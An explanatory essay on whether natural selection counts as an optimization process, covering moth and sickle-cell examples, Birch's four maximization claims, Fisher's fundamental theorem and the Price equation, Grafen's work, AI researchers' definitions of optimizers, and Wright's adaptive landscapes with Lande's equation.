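# Whether natural selection is an optimization process

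## What it means to call natural selection an optimizer

Natural selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs because heritable variants differ in survival or reproduction. Together with mutation, which supplies new variants, it is the standard explanation for eyes, wings and other traits that look engineered. Many biologists describe it as an optimizing process, usually meaning that it maximizes a quantity called fitness. In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes three ecology textbooks that adopt this as a working assumption, and contrasts them with the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, who wrote that "hill-climbing metaphors are too crude" for populations with real systems of inheritance. The two sides accept the same theory of evolution and disagree partly about facts concerning genes and environments, but much of the disagreement arises because "fitness"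 and "maximize" each have several meanings in the literature.

### One gene in a population of moths

Imagine a wood in which soot has blackened the tree trunks. Moths rest on the trunks by day, and birds eat the moths they notice. A moth's colour depends on a single gene, a stretch of DNA that affects some trait. The gene has two versions, or alleles: D, which makes a moth dark, and d, which leaves it pale. Each moth inherits one copy of the gene from each parent, so there are three possible genotypes: DD, Dd and dd. One copy of D is enough to make a moth dark, so DD and Dd moths have the same phenotype, or observable traits. Moths with two identical copies are homozygotes, and Dd moths are heterozygotes.

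Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment. Suppose 60 per cent of dark moths and 40 per cent of pale ones survive to breed, and all survivors have the same expected number of offspring. We can then use the survival rates, 0.6 and 0.4, as fitness values. If the dominant allele for dark colour, D, makes up 10 per cent of allele copies and the moths mate at random, 10,000 of them will include about 100 DD, 1,800 Dd and 8,100 dd. Birds eat some of each, leaving 60, 1,080 and 3,240 to breed. D's share of the copies rises to 13.7 per cent among the survivors without any moth changing colour, and the next generation inherits the new proportion.

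These are the fitnesses of organisms. An allele also has a fitness, which is the average over the moths that carry it. For D this is 0.6. For d it is 0.42, slightly higher than the fitness of a pale moth, because some copies of d are in dark moths. The population's mean fitness is the average over all its members, and it rises in one generation from 0.438 to about 0.451. In this wood, dark moths are fitter than pale ones, D is fitter than d, and mean fitness rises as D spreads. In other populations the three kinds of fitness do not agree in this way, and much of the dispute about optimization concerns those populations.

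### The parts of an optimization problem

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from how computer scientists use the term "optimization". An optimization problem consists of an objective function, the quantity to raise or lower, and a feasible region, the set of options to search. A procedure for solving the problem also needs a rule for moving from one option to another and a test for when to stop.

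Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of two. Its objective function is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the square root of two, and its options are the numbers a computer can store. The program starts with a guess of 1.0. It computes the slope of the objective function, 4x(x² − 2), which is −4 at that point, and moves the guess against the slope by a thousandth of that amount, to 1.004. It repeats this step until the slope is within a hundred-millionth of zero, when the guess is very close to 1.41421356.

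In the moth wood, the options and the rule of movement exist independently of any biologist. The options at any moment are the alleles in the population and those that mutation can make from them. The rule is the combined effect of which moths die, which moths mate and how genes pass to offspring. But the program computes its objective function at every step and uses the result, while nothing in the wood computes fitness. A biologist calculates it from the number of moths that survive the birds, and chooses whether to do so for alleles, moths or the whole population, and over how long a period. In that sense, the biologist supplies the objective function. The wood also has no stopping test. Allele frequencies may settle at an equilibrium, but births and deaths continue, and a new mutation or cleaner tree trunks will start the frequencies moving again.

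In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, the biologist Alan Grafen (2008) formalizes the theorist's contribution as an "optimization programme", which is to find the phenotype φ, from a set Φ of possible phenotypes, for which f(φ) is largest. Φ represents what physiology, physics and the available information allow, and f measures success. The programme contains no genes, generations or population. Grafen considers this an advantage because one can state the problem exactly without claiming that any population solves it, and then investigate when populations do.

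Which phenotype is optimal depends on the choice of Φ and f. Birch points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) that the formalism accepts any set of phenotypes and any function that gives each of them a number. If Φ contains only dark and pale, then dark is optimal in the sooty wood. If Φ also contains a moth that tastes foul to birds, dark may not be optimal. The claim that selection optimizes moths is therefore incomplete without a list of the moths that were possible and a measure of how well each would have done.

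### Four claims about maximization

Birch classifies biologists' claims about fitness in two ways. The first is by whether a claim is about the mean fitness of a population or the fitness of individual organisms. The second is by whether it is about the state in which a population stops changing or the direction in which it changes before then.

| | At equilibrium | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
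| Mean fitness | MAX-A | MAX-B |
| Individual fitness | MAX-C | MAX-D |

MAX-A is the claim that a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum, so that any change in allele frequencies would lower it. A sooty wood in which every moth is DD is an example, because introducing copies of d would lower average survival below 0.6. MAX-B is the claim that selection reliably changes allele frequencies in a way that raises mean fitness, even if something else, such as mutation, keeps mean fitness from reaching its maximum. The rise in mean fitness from 0.438 to 0.451 is an example.

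MAX-C is the claim that a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every member has the phenotype that maximizes its own fitness among the feasible options. If it holds for a species of bird, each bird at equilibrium lays the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young, given how much food a parent can carry. Where relatives affect one another, biologists usually replace fitness with inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. MAX-D is the matching claim about how populations change. If it holds and the birds lay too few eggs, selection will reliably shift the population towards the best number.

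MAX-A and MAX-B fit a picture common in genetics, in which a population climbs a landscape whose height is mean fitness. MAX-C and MAX-D are closer to economics, treating an organism as if it were an agent choosing the best available strategy. Grafen thinks this difference has led the two camps to argue about different things. A bird's options are phenotypes, such as clutch sizes, whereas the options on the landscape are sets of genotype frequencies, which no individual bird has. So on Grafen's view, the many proofs that mean fitness can fall do not bear on what field biologists mean by optimization.

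All four claims are true in the moth wood, so they are easy to mistake for a single claim. Mathematicians have proved MAX-A and MAX-B for populations of roughly this kind, where a single gene matters, mating is random, selection acts only through survival, and fitness does not depend on how common each type is. Birch stresses that the proofs fail if any of these conditions is not met. Outside such cases, none of the four claims implies another.

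Either MAX-A or MAX-B could be true without the other. If every peak of mean fitness were an equilibrium and every equilibrium a peak, but populations that started elsewhere cycled forever without gaining fitness, MAX-A would be true and MAX-B false. Conversely, mean fitness could rise in every generation and still never reach a peak, because the gains could keep shrinking. If it rose by one unit in the first generation, half a unit in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the total gain would always stay below two units, however high the peak. Birch makes this point about Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many readers took the theorem as a proof that mean fitness never falls, but even such a proof would not show that mean fitness reaches a maximum.

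Likewise, neither MAX-C nor MAX-D implies the other. In some populations, types compete as in rock-paper-scissors: a second type displaces the first, a third displaces the second, and the first then displaces the third. Each type beats the one before it, but the population gets no closer to an optimum, whether or not it would stay at one if it got there. Conversely, selection could always move a population towards the best phenotype and still leave it stuck partway.

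Sickle-cell anaemia shows that selection can maximize mean fitness while leaving most individuals without the best phenotype. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle allele, S, have some protection against the disease. People with two copies have anaemia, and people with none have no protection. Suppose the fitnesses are 1.0 for one copy, 0.2 for two and 0.9 for none. Selection then keeps S at one in nine copies of the gene. Mean fitness is then about 0.91, and any shift in allele frequency lowers it, as MAX-A requires. But only a fifth of the population has the best phenotype, so MAX-C fails.

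The example also distinguishes MAX-B from MAX-D. If the same population starts with S at half of all copies, then under random mating half the people have protection without anaemia, and mean fitness is 0.775. Selection then reduces S to one copy in nine, which raises mean fitness to 0.91 but lowers the share of people with the best phenotype from 50 per cent to 20.

A case can also satisfy MAX-C and violate MAX-A. In a crowded forest, tall trees shade short ones, so each tree does best by growing tall if its neighbours are tall, even though all of them might produce more seed if all were short. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which each member does the best it can given what the others do. Birch notes that mean fitness at a Nash equilibrium is rarely at its maximum and sometimes at its minimum.

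The claims conflict less over sickle-cell if they apply to different spans of time. MAX-A and MAX-B usually refer to short-term change among existing alleles. Over a longer period, a mutation might appear that protects against malaria without causing anaemia in anyone, and it would spread. The theorist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar, with temporary stops that depend on genetic detail and a final stop that depends mainly on which phenotype does best. Birch accepts this as a defence of MAX-C for the long run but not of MAX-D, because the argument doesn't show that populations reliably reach the final stop, which requires suitable mutations and an environment that stays stable long enough. Birch advises giving up the search for a universal principle and finding out, trait by trait, whether the conditions for maximization held.

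### Optimizers without minds

All four claims are about fitness. Other writers, most of them with artificial intelligence in mind, have tried to define what makes any process an optimizer, whatever it optimizes, but they have not agreed on a definition. *Defining optimization*, a page of the Dovetail research wiki, says that people in the field currently feel they know optimization when they see it but have no accepted formal definition.

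In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by its results alone. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. The score in bits is the base-two logarithm of the ratio of all possible outcomes to those at least as good as the one that occurred. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because it is in the top quarter. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits.

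For natural selection, the ordering could be fitness, but it is harder to decide which outcomes to count. Suppose selection has arrived at the single best version of a gene 300 DNA letters long. The gene scores 600 bits when compared with all 4³⁰⁰, or 2⁶⁰⁰, sequences of that length, but just under 10 bits when compared with only its predecessor and the 900 sequences one mutation away from that predecessor. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the general objection that "a million random tries" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to try at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* addresses this with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts. The natural counterpart here would be the same population with the same mutations and the same luck, but with no differences in survival or reproduction between variants. That baseline is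 sensible, but it still has to be estimated.

If an observer could make up the ordering after seeing the outcome, any outcome could be ranked highest. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that the assumption of an optimizer help with prediction. The observer infers the ordering from some of the evidence and then checks it against the rest. There is no need to attribute a preference for heads to a coin that always lands heads, since "it always lands heads" is a shorter description and predicts just as well. Calling a process an optimizer becomes useful when an observer can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it. An ecologist who predicts the colour of moths from the colour of bark, without knowing which mutation will produce it, is in this position, provided that the predictions come true. The rock-paper-scissors populations pose a different problem, because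 their three types beat one another in a circle and the outcomes of competition therefore do not yield an ordering at all.

Flint drops the ordering. An optimizing system, in this definition, is one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. The square-root program qualifies: overwrite its current guess in the middle of a run and it still ends at 1.41421356. So does a ball in a valley. Billiard balls in motion do not, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest, and neither does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. Flint does not require that one part of the system do the optimizing and another part undergo it. A growing tree has no such division, yet it recovers from lost branches and reaches full size. (Flint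 considers whether natural selection is what optimizes the tree, and answers that it may explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth.)

Under this definition, anyone who calls selection an optimizer has to name the system, its target and the disturbances it can recover from. The moths in the wood meet the definition. If a few thousand pale moths are released there, the frequency of D drops and then climbs back. But if every copy of D is removed, the moths stay pale until mutation supplies another. The sickle-cell population also meets the definition. From any mixture of the two alleles, it returns to the point where S makes up one in nine copies of the gene. This is a very small target, and most members of the population lack the best phenotype there. Birch also describes equilibria to which populations converge even though fitness there is at a minimum. Robust convergence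 therefore shows that a process has a target, but not whether that target has anything to do with high fitness.

Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, objected that some definitions of this general type would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. The cap keeps water inside the bottle, and the arrangements of water molecules inside the bottle are a tiny fraction of those possible without the cap. Filan also asked about the human liver. A person without a liver would earn nothing, so a definition based on results might count the liver as an optimizer of that person's bank balance. Flint answers that the capped bottle stays where it was rather than moving from a large set of configurations to a small one, and that a molecule placed outside shows no tendency to return. He thinks the question about the liver is mistaken because the optimizing system is the person together with the surrounding economy.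 He compares asking which organ does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

To answer Filan's objection, natural selection has to do more than keep things as they are. A population that returns to dark after an influx of pale moths meets this condition, whereas one that stays dark because no pale allele exists is like the capped bottle. People shaped the bottle cap to hold water in, but the cap itself doesn't optimize anything. Likewise, an optimizing process might have produced a moth's colour without the moth being an optimizer.

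Some writers conclude that whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works internally rather than on its results. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) quotes a definition from work on AI training under which a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches through options and scores them by an explicitly represented objective. Natural selection would not qualify, because it has no explicit objective. Demski finds the definition useful but too narrow to be the only one, and divides optimization into two kinds, selection and control.

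Demski's example of "selection", a term that here covers far more than biology, is an algorithm that builds a candidate solution, gets a score for it, tries another and eventually outputs one. Earlier trials do not alter the quality of later candidates, and only the final output matters. The example of "control" is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path and cannot undo a turn. Each correction affects where it can go next, and to work out how small a target it has hit, one has to imagine the paths it never flew.

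Demski calls evolution "obviously a selection process", but admits that it behaves more like an algorithm that has to perform acceptably the whole time it is running. In the moth example, many candidates are alive at once and the birds test them all, which fits selection. Yet each generation starts from the survivors of the last, a lost allele gets no second trial unless mutation recreates it, and the process never produces a final moth. Where fitness depends on what other organisms are doing, earlier results also change the fitness of later candidates. A comment titled *I used to define "agent" as "both a searcher and a controller"* combines selection and control: "evolution searches using a process of iterative control". Its example is a virus that keeps mutating while people try to wipe it out, so that evolution steers events, in the short term, towards states in which the virus still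 exists. The comment adds that evolution could also be described as steering the world, in the long term, towards states in which all organisms have high fitness. The virus example does not support this long-term claim, which needs the same kind of evidence as MAX-B and MAX-D.

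## Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection

The best-known argument for MAX-B, the claim that selection reliably raises mean fitness, rests on a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher wrote that the "rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time" equals its genetic variance in fitness at that time. His "fitness of any organism" is the mean fitness of a population, and his "genetic variance" is what geneticists now call additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in a trait that can be predicted by summing the average effects of alleles. He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

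A variance is an average of squared differences and so cannot be negative, which led many readers to conclude that mean fitness never falls. The American geneticist Sewall Wright took the theorem to support a picture of populations climbing to peaks of mean fitness by the steepest route. This is roughly right for populations like the one in the moth wood, and Bourrat (2020) goes through the standard proof for such populations in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*. But population geneticists later described many populations whose mean fitness falls under selection, and most of these geneticists decided that the theorem was false or held only in special cases. Fisher himself had described such a population in 1941. According to Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Fisher protested that same year that he had never written about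 the evolution of mean fitness.

Most specialists now accept the explanation that Price gave in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (1972). He argued that the theorem is correct, and as general as Fisher claimed, but covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to changes in allele frequencies. One piece of evidence is that Fisher measured fitness as roughly birth rate minus death rate. The average of this measure has to stay near zero over long periods, or the species would die out or overrun the earth. Fisher knew this, so he can't have thought that the total change always equals a variance that is almost always positive. Just before stating the theorem, he also refers to the increase "due to all changes in gene ratio", meaning changes in allele frequencies. He counted every other influence on mean fitness as part of the environment, including climate, crowding,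 rival species and even the other genes that accompany an allele. Price blamed "forty years of bewilderment" on Fisher's failure to invent a symbol for the partial change. *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2005), by the philosopher Anya Plutynski, also defends the theorem as true if readers take its terms strictly as Fisher defined them.

### Average effects and the one-gene result

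To calculate the partial change, we need a number for what each allele contributes to fitness. Fisher obtained it by fitting a straight line. In the moth wood, the horizontal axis is the number of copies of the dark allele D that a moth carries (0, 1 or 2) and the vertical axis is its fitness (0.4, 0.6 or 0.6). The three points do not lie on a line, because a second copy of D adds nothing. The least-squares line is the one that makes the squared vertical distances between moths and line as small as possible on average. When D makes up 10 per cent of allele copies, it is:

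fitted fitness = 0.402 + 0.18 × (number of copies of D)

The line is almost exact for pale moths and close for Dd moths (0.582). It is badly wrong for DD moths (0.762), but only one moth in a hundred is DD, so they have little influence on the line. The slope, 0.18, is the average effect of replacing one copy of d with one copy of D. The additive genetic variance is the variance of the fitted values, about 0.0058. The total variance in fitness between genotypes is about 0.0062.

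Proving the theorem for one gene takes three steps. Let x be a moth's number of copies of D, w its fitness, w̄ the mean fitness and b the slope of the line.

1. Moths contribute to the next generation in proportion to their fitness, so the mean of x changes by Cov(x, w)/w̄. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if moths with more copies of D tend to be fitter.
2. If the line stayed where it was, mean fitness would change by b times that amount, or b × Cov(x, w)/w̄. This is Fisher's partial change.
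3. The slope of a least-squares line is Cov(x, w)/Var(x), so Cov(x, w) equals b × Var(x). Substituting this into the second step gives:

partial change = b² × Var(x)/w̄ = additive genetic variance/mean fitness

For the moths, this is 0.0058/0.438, or about 0.0133. Fisher worked in continuous time, where there is no division by mean fitness. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) derives both versions. None of the three steps depends on who mates with whom. With many genes, a regression on all the alleles at once replaces the single line. The result is the same whatever the dominance or epistasis, as long as inheritance is Mendelian and the alleles do not mutate.

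The actual rise in the moths' mean fitness is 0.0130, slightly less than the partial change. Because D is now more common, a larger share of the copies of d are in dark moths, which narrows D's advantage and lowers the slope from 0.18 to 0.173. Fisher counted this as a change in the environment, even though no genotype has become less fit and the birds and trees have not changed.

### The Price equation and two asexual populations

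In other populations, the gap between the partial and total change is much larger. It is easiest to see in asexual organisms whose offspring are exact copies of their parents, because all the variance in fitness between types is then additive. A formula that Price published in the early 1970s, now called the Price equation, splits the change in the mean of any trait z into two parts:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

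Here Δz is the difference between a parent's value of z and the average value among its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The first term is the change due to parents with high values of z having more (or fewer) offspring than others. The second is the change due to offspring differing from their parents. The equation is true of any population by arithmetic alone, so it makes no prediction until someone supplies the values. If z is the number of copies of D, fair inheritance makes the second term zero, which leaves the first step of the derivation above. If z is fitness itself and the organisms are asexual, the first term is Var(w)/w̄, Fisher's partial change, and the second is the rest of the change in mean fitness.

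Frank shows that the theorem and the Price equation follow from the rule for the change in a product. If b and x change, the change in bx is b times the change in x, plus the new value of x times the change in b. Fisher's partial change is the first term, where b represents the average effects and x the allele frequencies.

Suppose two asexual types are equally common and have fixed fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.0. Mean fitness is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the partial change is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.0091. The fitter type grows from 50 to 54.5 per cent of the population, which raises mean fitness to about 1.1091, so the partial change equals the total change in this case.

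Now suppose that some individuals are selfish and that selfishness harms everyone. If x is the selfish share of the population, selfish individuals have fitness 2.2 − x and the rest have fitness 2 − x. At x = 0.5 the fitnesses are 1.7 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.6. The variance is again 0.01, so the partial change is 0.01/1.6, or 0.00625. The selfish share rises to 0.53125, which lowers the fitness of both types by 0.03125. Mean fitness therefore falls from 1.6 to 1.575.

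| | Fixed fitnesses | Selfishness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness at the start | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Variance in fitness | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Partial change | +0.0091 | +0.00625 |
| Change in the fitness of each type | 0 | −0.03125 |
| Total change in mean fitness | +0.0091 | −0.025 |

Selfish individuals always have an advantage of 0.2, so they spread until they make up almost the whole population. If a population starts with only a few of them, its mean fitness falls from nearly 2.0 to 1.2, even though the partial change is positive in every generation.

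Price found the theorem disappointing because it guarantees an improvement only "under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Since those conditions keep changing, he thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, adds that the average effects used in one generation may differ from those used in the next. The theorem therefore does not identify any quantity that is sure to increase over two generations, let alone over the thousands needed to evolve an eye.

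### What the partial change measures

Even so, the theorem might support a weaker form of MAX-B, in which selection always pushes mean fitness up but other causes sometimes push it down by more. That depends on whether the partial change is the effect of selection.

Frank thinks that the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher attributed to changes in allele frequencies is a reasonable measure of the effect of natural selection. A physicist can isolate the force of gravity on a body without predicting the body's path, which also depends on friction and on where it started. Fisher singled out allele frequencies because parents pass changes in them directly to the next generation, whereas mating reshuffles the combinations in which alleles occur.

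Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, supports the same view with the test that a measure of selection should be zero when all individuals are equally fit. In a population where 20 per cent of individuals have two copies of an allele, 40 per cent have one and 40 per cent have none, with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, the partial change is 0.0114. Mean fitness rises by only 0.0074 if the individuals mate at random, but by 0.0220 if each fertilizes itself. If the same three numbers are instead heights and everyone is equally fit, allele frequencies stay the same, but mean height falls by 0.004 under random mating and rises by 0.010 under self-fertilization. Selection cannot cause these changes in height, which occur because mating changes the proportion of heterozygotes. When the numbers are fitnesses, the total change differs from the partial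 change by almost the same amounts, so Grafen concludes that this part of the change should not be credited to selection either.

The remaining changes are in the fitness of the types themselves, such as the loss of 0.03125 in the selfish population. Grafen excludes these because they come after selection has acted. Selection has no foresight, so its effect should be measured with the fitnesses at the time it acts. Grafen also points out that the total change in mean fitness can reveal little about adaptation. If limited food or space keeps a population at a constant size, the mean number of surviving offspring per parent is always one, so the total change is always zero, even though adaptations evolve as fast as in any other population.

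Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes a population of selfish and less selfish individuals. Mean fitness would be higher if there were less selfishness, but the population evolves towards more of it. The direction of evolution therefore depends on what makes an individual fitter than its neighbours. In Gardner's view, populations with falling mean fitness refute the idea that adaptation is for the good of the species, but not the idea that individuals are adapted to maximize their own fitness. Gardner makes an exception for interactions between relatives. The theorem remains true there, but it shows what an individual is adapted to do only if inclusive fitness replaces the individual's own reproduction.

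The mathematician Warren Ewens, who brought Price's reading to population geneticists' attention in 1989, accepts the theorem but denies that the partial change is the effect of selection. On Ewens's interpretation, as Birch explains it, the partial change is the part that we can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. In Grafen's example, the partial change is 0.0114 under both random mating and self-fertilization, while the total change differs by a factor of three. This is a mathematical fact about the partial change, but it concerns what an observer can calculate and does not separate one cause from another.

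In *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2008), the philosopher Samir Okasha proposed, as a compromise, that the partial change is the effect of selection acting in a constant environment. This requires the environment to include the mix of genotypes in the population. Otherwise the moths would be a counterexample, since D's average effect fell while the wood stayed the same. Okasha defends this broad use of "environment" on the grounds that, for a single allele, all the other genes are part of the surroundings, including the other copy in the same moth.

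Birch replies that even if we accept this usage, the claim is empty in the cases that matter. Where dominance, epistasis or frequency dependence affects the average effects, selection cannot act in a constant environment, because selection itself changes the environment. In the selfish population, the environment changes because selfish individuals become more common as they spread. Okasha's version of MAX-B then amounts to the undisputed claim that MAX-B holds when genes do not interact and fitness does not depend on frequency.

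Birch's argument seems decisive against using the theorem to support MAX-B. The partial change leaves out effects that selection itself produces, so its sign doesn't show whether selection raises or lowers mean fitness. But Grafen and Gardner are right that the total change in mean fitness is a poor guide to adaptation, and neither of their positions depends on MAX-B. Frank doesn't expect those who find it useful to isolate one force in this way to agree with those who find it misleading, and he recommends understanding both views.

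Field biologists have become more interested in additive genetic variance in fitness, the right-hand side of the theorem, because it indicates how fast a population could adapt. Arun, Angus-Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the additive genetic variance for relative fitness*, estimate it from changes in allele frequency.

### From the partial change to the total

Ten pages after the theorem, Fisher gave an equation for the total change in mean fitness. The rate of change equals the additive genetic variance minus terms for the deterioration of the environment and for crowding. The equation attracted little attention until Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, built a model to test it. In the model, fitness depends on how close a trait, such as body size, is to an optimum. The optimum moves at a steady rate, as it might in a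 warming climate, and mutation keeps adding variation.

The population eventually follows the optimum at a constant distance. The distance is greater if the optimum moves faster or selection is weaker, and smaller if mutation supplies more variation. The additive genetic variance in fitness remains positive, so selection continues to improve the fit between organisms and environment, but the deterioration of the environment exactly cancels this improvement and mean fitness stays constant.

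Grafen's equation has two terms that Fisher's lacks. One is for mutation, which lowers mean fitness by scattering the population around its average, and the other is for selection that raises mean fitness by removing individuals at the extremes. Because the second is also an effect of selection, Grafen, the theorem's most persistent defender, concedes that Fisher was not quite right to identify the additive genetic variance with the effect of natural selection. That variance reflects only selection that shifts the average of a trait.

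Mutation can also lower mean fitness in simpler settings. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) proves that, for asexual organisms in an unchanging environment, the change in mean fitness equals Fisher's selection term plus a term for the effects of new mutations. If every member of a population already has the best genotype, the selection term is zero and the mutation term can only be negative.

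A 2018 paper by the creationists William Basener and John Sanford claimed that the theorem predicts that fitness declines once mutations are included. Hancock describes a published reply to it in *Fisher, Fitness, and the Fundamentals of Population Genetics*. The decline came from assuming that almost no mutations are beneficial, and from using a kind of distribution of mutation effects that its originator had designed for a different purpose. Hancock and Dan Stern Cardinale ran simulations with distributions based on experiments, in which 99 per cent of mutations were harmful, and their populations grew over 50,000 generations.

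### The theorem in terms of information

*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) avoids the dispute over mean fitness by changing what the variance in fitness is supposed to equal. It considers types that reproduce continuously, each at a rate that may depend on the numbers of all the others. If a type makes up a share p of the population, then p changes at a rate of p times the amount by which the type's fitness exceeds the mean. Baez measures how fast the whole mix is changing by squaring each share's rate of change, dividing by the share, adding up the results and taking the square root. The result is called the Fisher speed, after a measure of information that Fisher introduced in the 1920s. Over a short interval, it determines how much information an observer gains by replacing the old mix with the new one.

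The theorem is that the square of the Fisher speed equals the variance in fitness. It refers to the total change in the mix, so nothing needs to be held constant. If we treat the fitnesses in the two asexual examples as continuous growth rates, both populations have a variance of 0.01 and a Fisher speed of 0.1, so they are changing equally fast, although mean fitness is rising in one and falling in the other. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) had already linked the theorem to Fisher information, but kept Fisher's partial change.

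Baez's version holds for almost any set of quantities that stay positive and change according to a fixed rule, since we can always define the "fitness" of each quantity as its growth rate. It is so general that it also holds for populations that are becoming worse adapted or cycling through the same states. It therefore shows that differences in fitness produce change, but not that the change improves adaptation.

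### Formal Darwinism

Grafen's larger project, Formal Darwinism, is about individuals rather than mean fitness, and so bears on MAX-C and MAX-D. It aims to connect the Price equation with the optimization programmes described in the previous section, in which the problem is to find the best of a set of possible phenotypes. Grafen uses two concepts to do this. There is "scope for selection" if the average of some heritable quantity, real or hypothetical, is expected to change in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if some phenotype in the set would be favoured if it were present.

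Grafen proves four links between these concepts and optimal behaviour:

- If every individual has the best phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each allele's frequency changes by its covariance with success.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best phenotype.

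The proofs assume that there is no mutation, inheritance is fair and all individuals face the same problem. The 2002 version also excludes social behaviour and frequency dependence. Grafen later extended the links to social behaviour using inclusive fitness, but Birch describes the work on frequency dependence as largely unfinished.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish MAX-C, because a population with neither scope nor potential for selection need not be at a stable equilibrium. Suppose a gene has alleles A and B, AB individuals have the best phenotype, and the whole population is AB. There is no scope for selection because all individuals are equally fit, and no potential because no possible phenotype would do better. Yet after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AA and a quarter are BB, so half lack the best phenotype. Conversely, the sickle-cell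 population stays at a stable equilibrium even though there is scope for selection, because its members differ in fitness.

Grafen has discussed such cases and acknowledges that they may cast doubt on the value of the links. Hammerstein's defence of MAX-C, that such populations are only at temporary stops, does not help here. Birch points out that it relies on new mutations, and Grafen's proofs assume there are none.

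## Adaptive landscapes and local peaks

The picture of a population climbing to a peak of fitness comes from a paper Sewall Wright wrote for a genetics congress in 1932. Wright started from the number of possible genotypes. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, recounts that even the low estimates of gene number at the time gave more combinations of alleles than there are particles in the universe, so a species can contain only a minute fraction of them at once. Wright drew the combinations as a network. With five genes of two alleles each, there are 32 kinds of fully homozygous organism, each one substitution away from five others and two away from ten. If each combination is given a height equal to its fitness, the network becomes a landscape, and a local peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours.

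Wright also drew a contour map with hills and valleys for biologists who disliked mathematics. The map was misleading because no sheet of paper can place every genotype beside all its neighbours. Wright estimated that an accurate map would need about 9,000 dimensions. A second version of the landscape avoids this problem by using each point to represent a whole population. The coordinates are allele frequencies, and the height is mean fitness. For the moth wood, the first version has three points, with dd at 0.4 and the two dark genotypes at 0.6. The second is a smooth curve that rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as the frequency of D goes from 0 to 1. MAX-A and MAX-B are claims about the second version, while most laboratory studies map the first.

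Wright wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but he worried that higher peaks might lie across valleys that selection could not cross. He thought that genetic drift could carry small populations across. Frank (2011) explains in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* that Fisher disagreed and argued that changing conditions could shift large populations just as well. Much of the later work has instead cast doubt on whether selection reaches the nearest peak easily.

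### Lande's equation and the route uphill

In the 1970s the geneticist Russell Lande derived an equation for landscapes whose axes are the average values of measurable traits, such as leg length. Arnold, Pfrender and Jones (2001), in *The adaptive landscape as a conceptual bridge between micro- and macroevolution*, give it as:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in the average traits over one generation. The gradient β lists how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each average, so it points in the direction of fastest increase. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries are the additive genetic variances of the traits, and the others are covariances between traits, which are positive if alleles that increase one trait tend to increase the other.

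Suppose that longer legs and a longer beak would improve fitness equally, so that the selection gradient β is (1, 1), but that the genetic variance is 1 for legs and only 0.1 for beaks, with no covariance. The response is (1, 0.1). The steepest route runs at 45 degrees to both axes, but the population moves at about 6 degrees to the leg axis, about 39 degrees away from the steepest route. Its gain in fitness is 77 per cent of what a step of the same length along the steepest route would give. As the legs approach their best length, selection on them weakens and the beak accounts for more of the remaining change, so the path curves. The path would be straight only if the gradient lined up with an axis of the genetic variation.

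Covariance can make a trait evolve in the opposite direction to the one selection favors. Suppose leg length and beak length each have a variance of 1, their covariance is −0.9, and the selection gradient β is (1, 0.5). The response is then (0.55, −0.4). Beaks get shorter although longer ones would be better, because most of the alleles that lengthen legs also shorten beaks. Mean fitness still rises because legs get longer. If the covariance is exactly −1 and the gradient is (1, 1), the response is zero, and the population stays on a slope for as long as the covariance lasts.

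Apart from such stalls, the equation supports MAX-B. Arnold and colleagues show that the predicted change in log mean fitness is never negative if the traits follow a bell-shaped distribution and the fitness of a phenotype does not depend on how common it is. They also think that trait landscapes are smoother than Wright's, because the height at each point is averaged over a population of varied individuals, which evens out small bumps. They answer critics who dismiss the landscape as a metaphor by saying that it depicts a set of equations. But the equations describe only the slope near a population's present position, and Arnold and colleagues warn that distant peaks in many published drawings may be imaginary.

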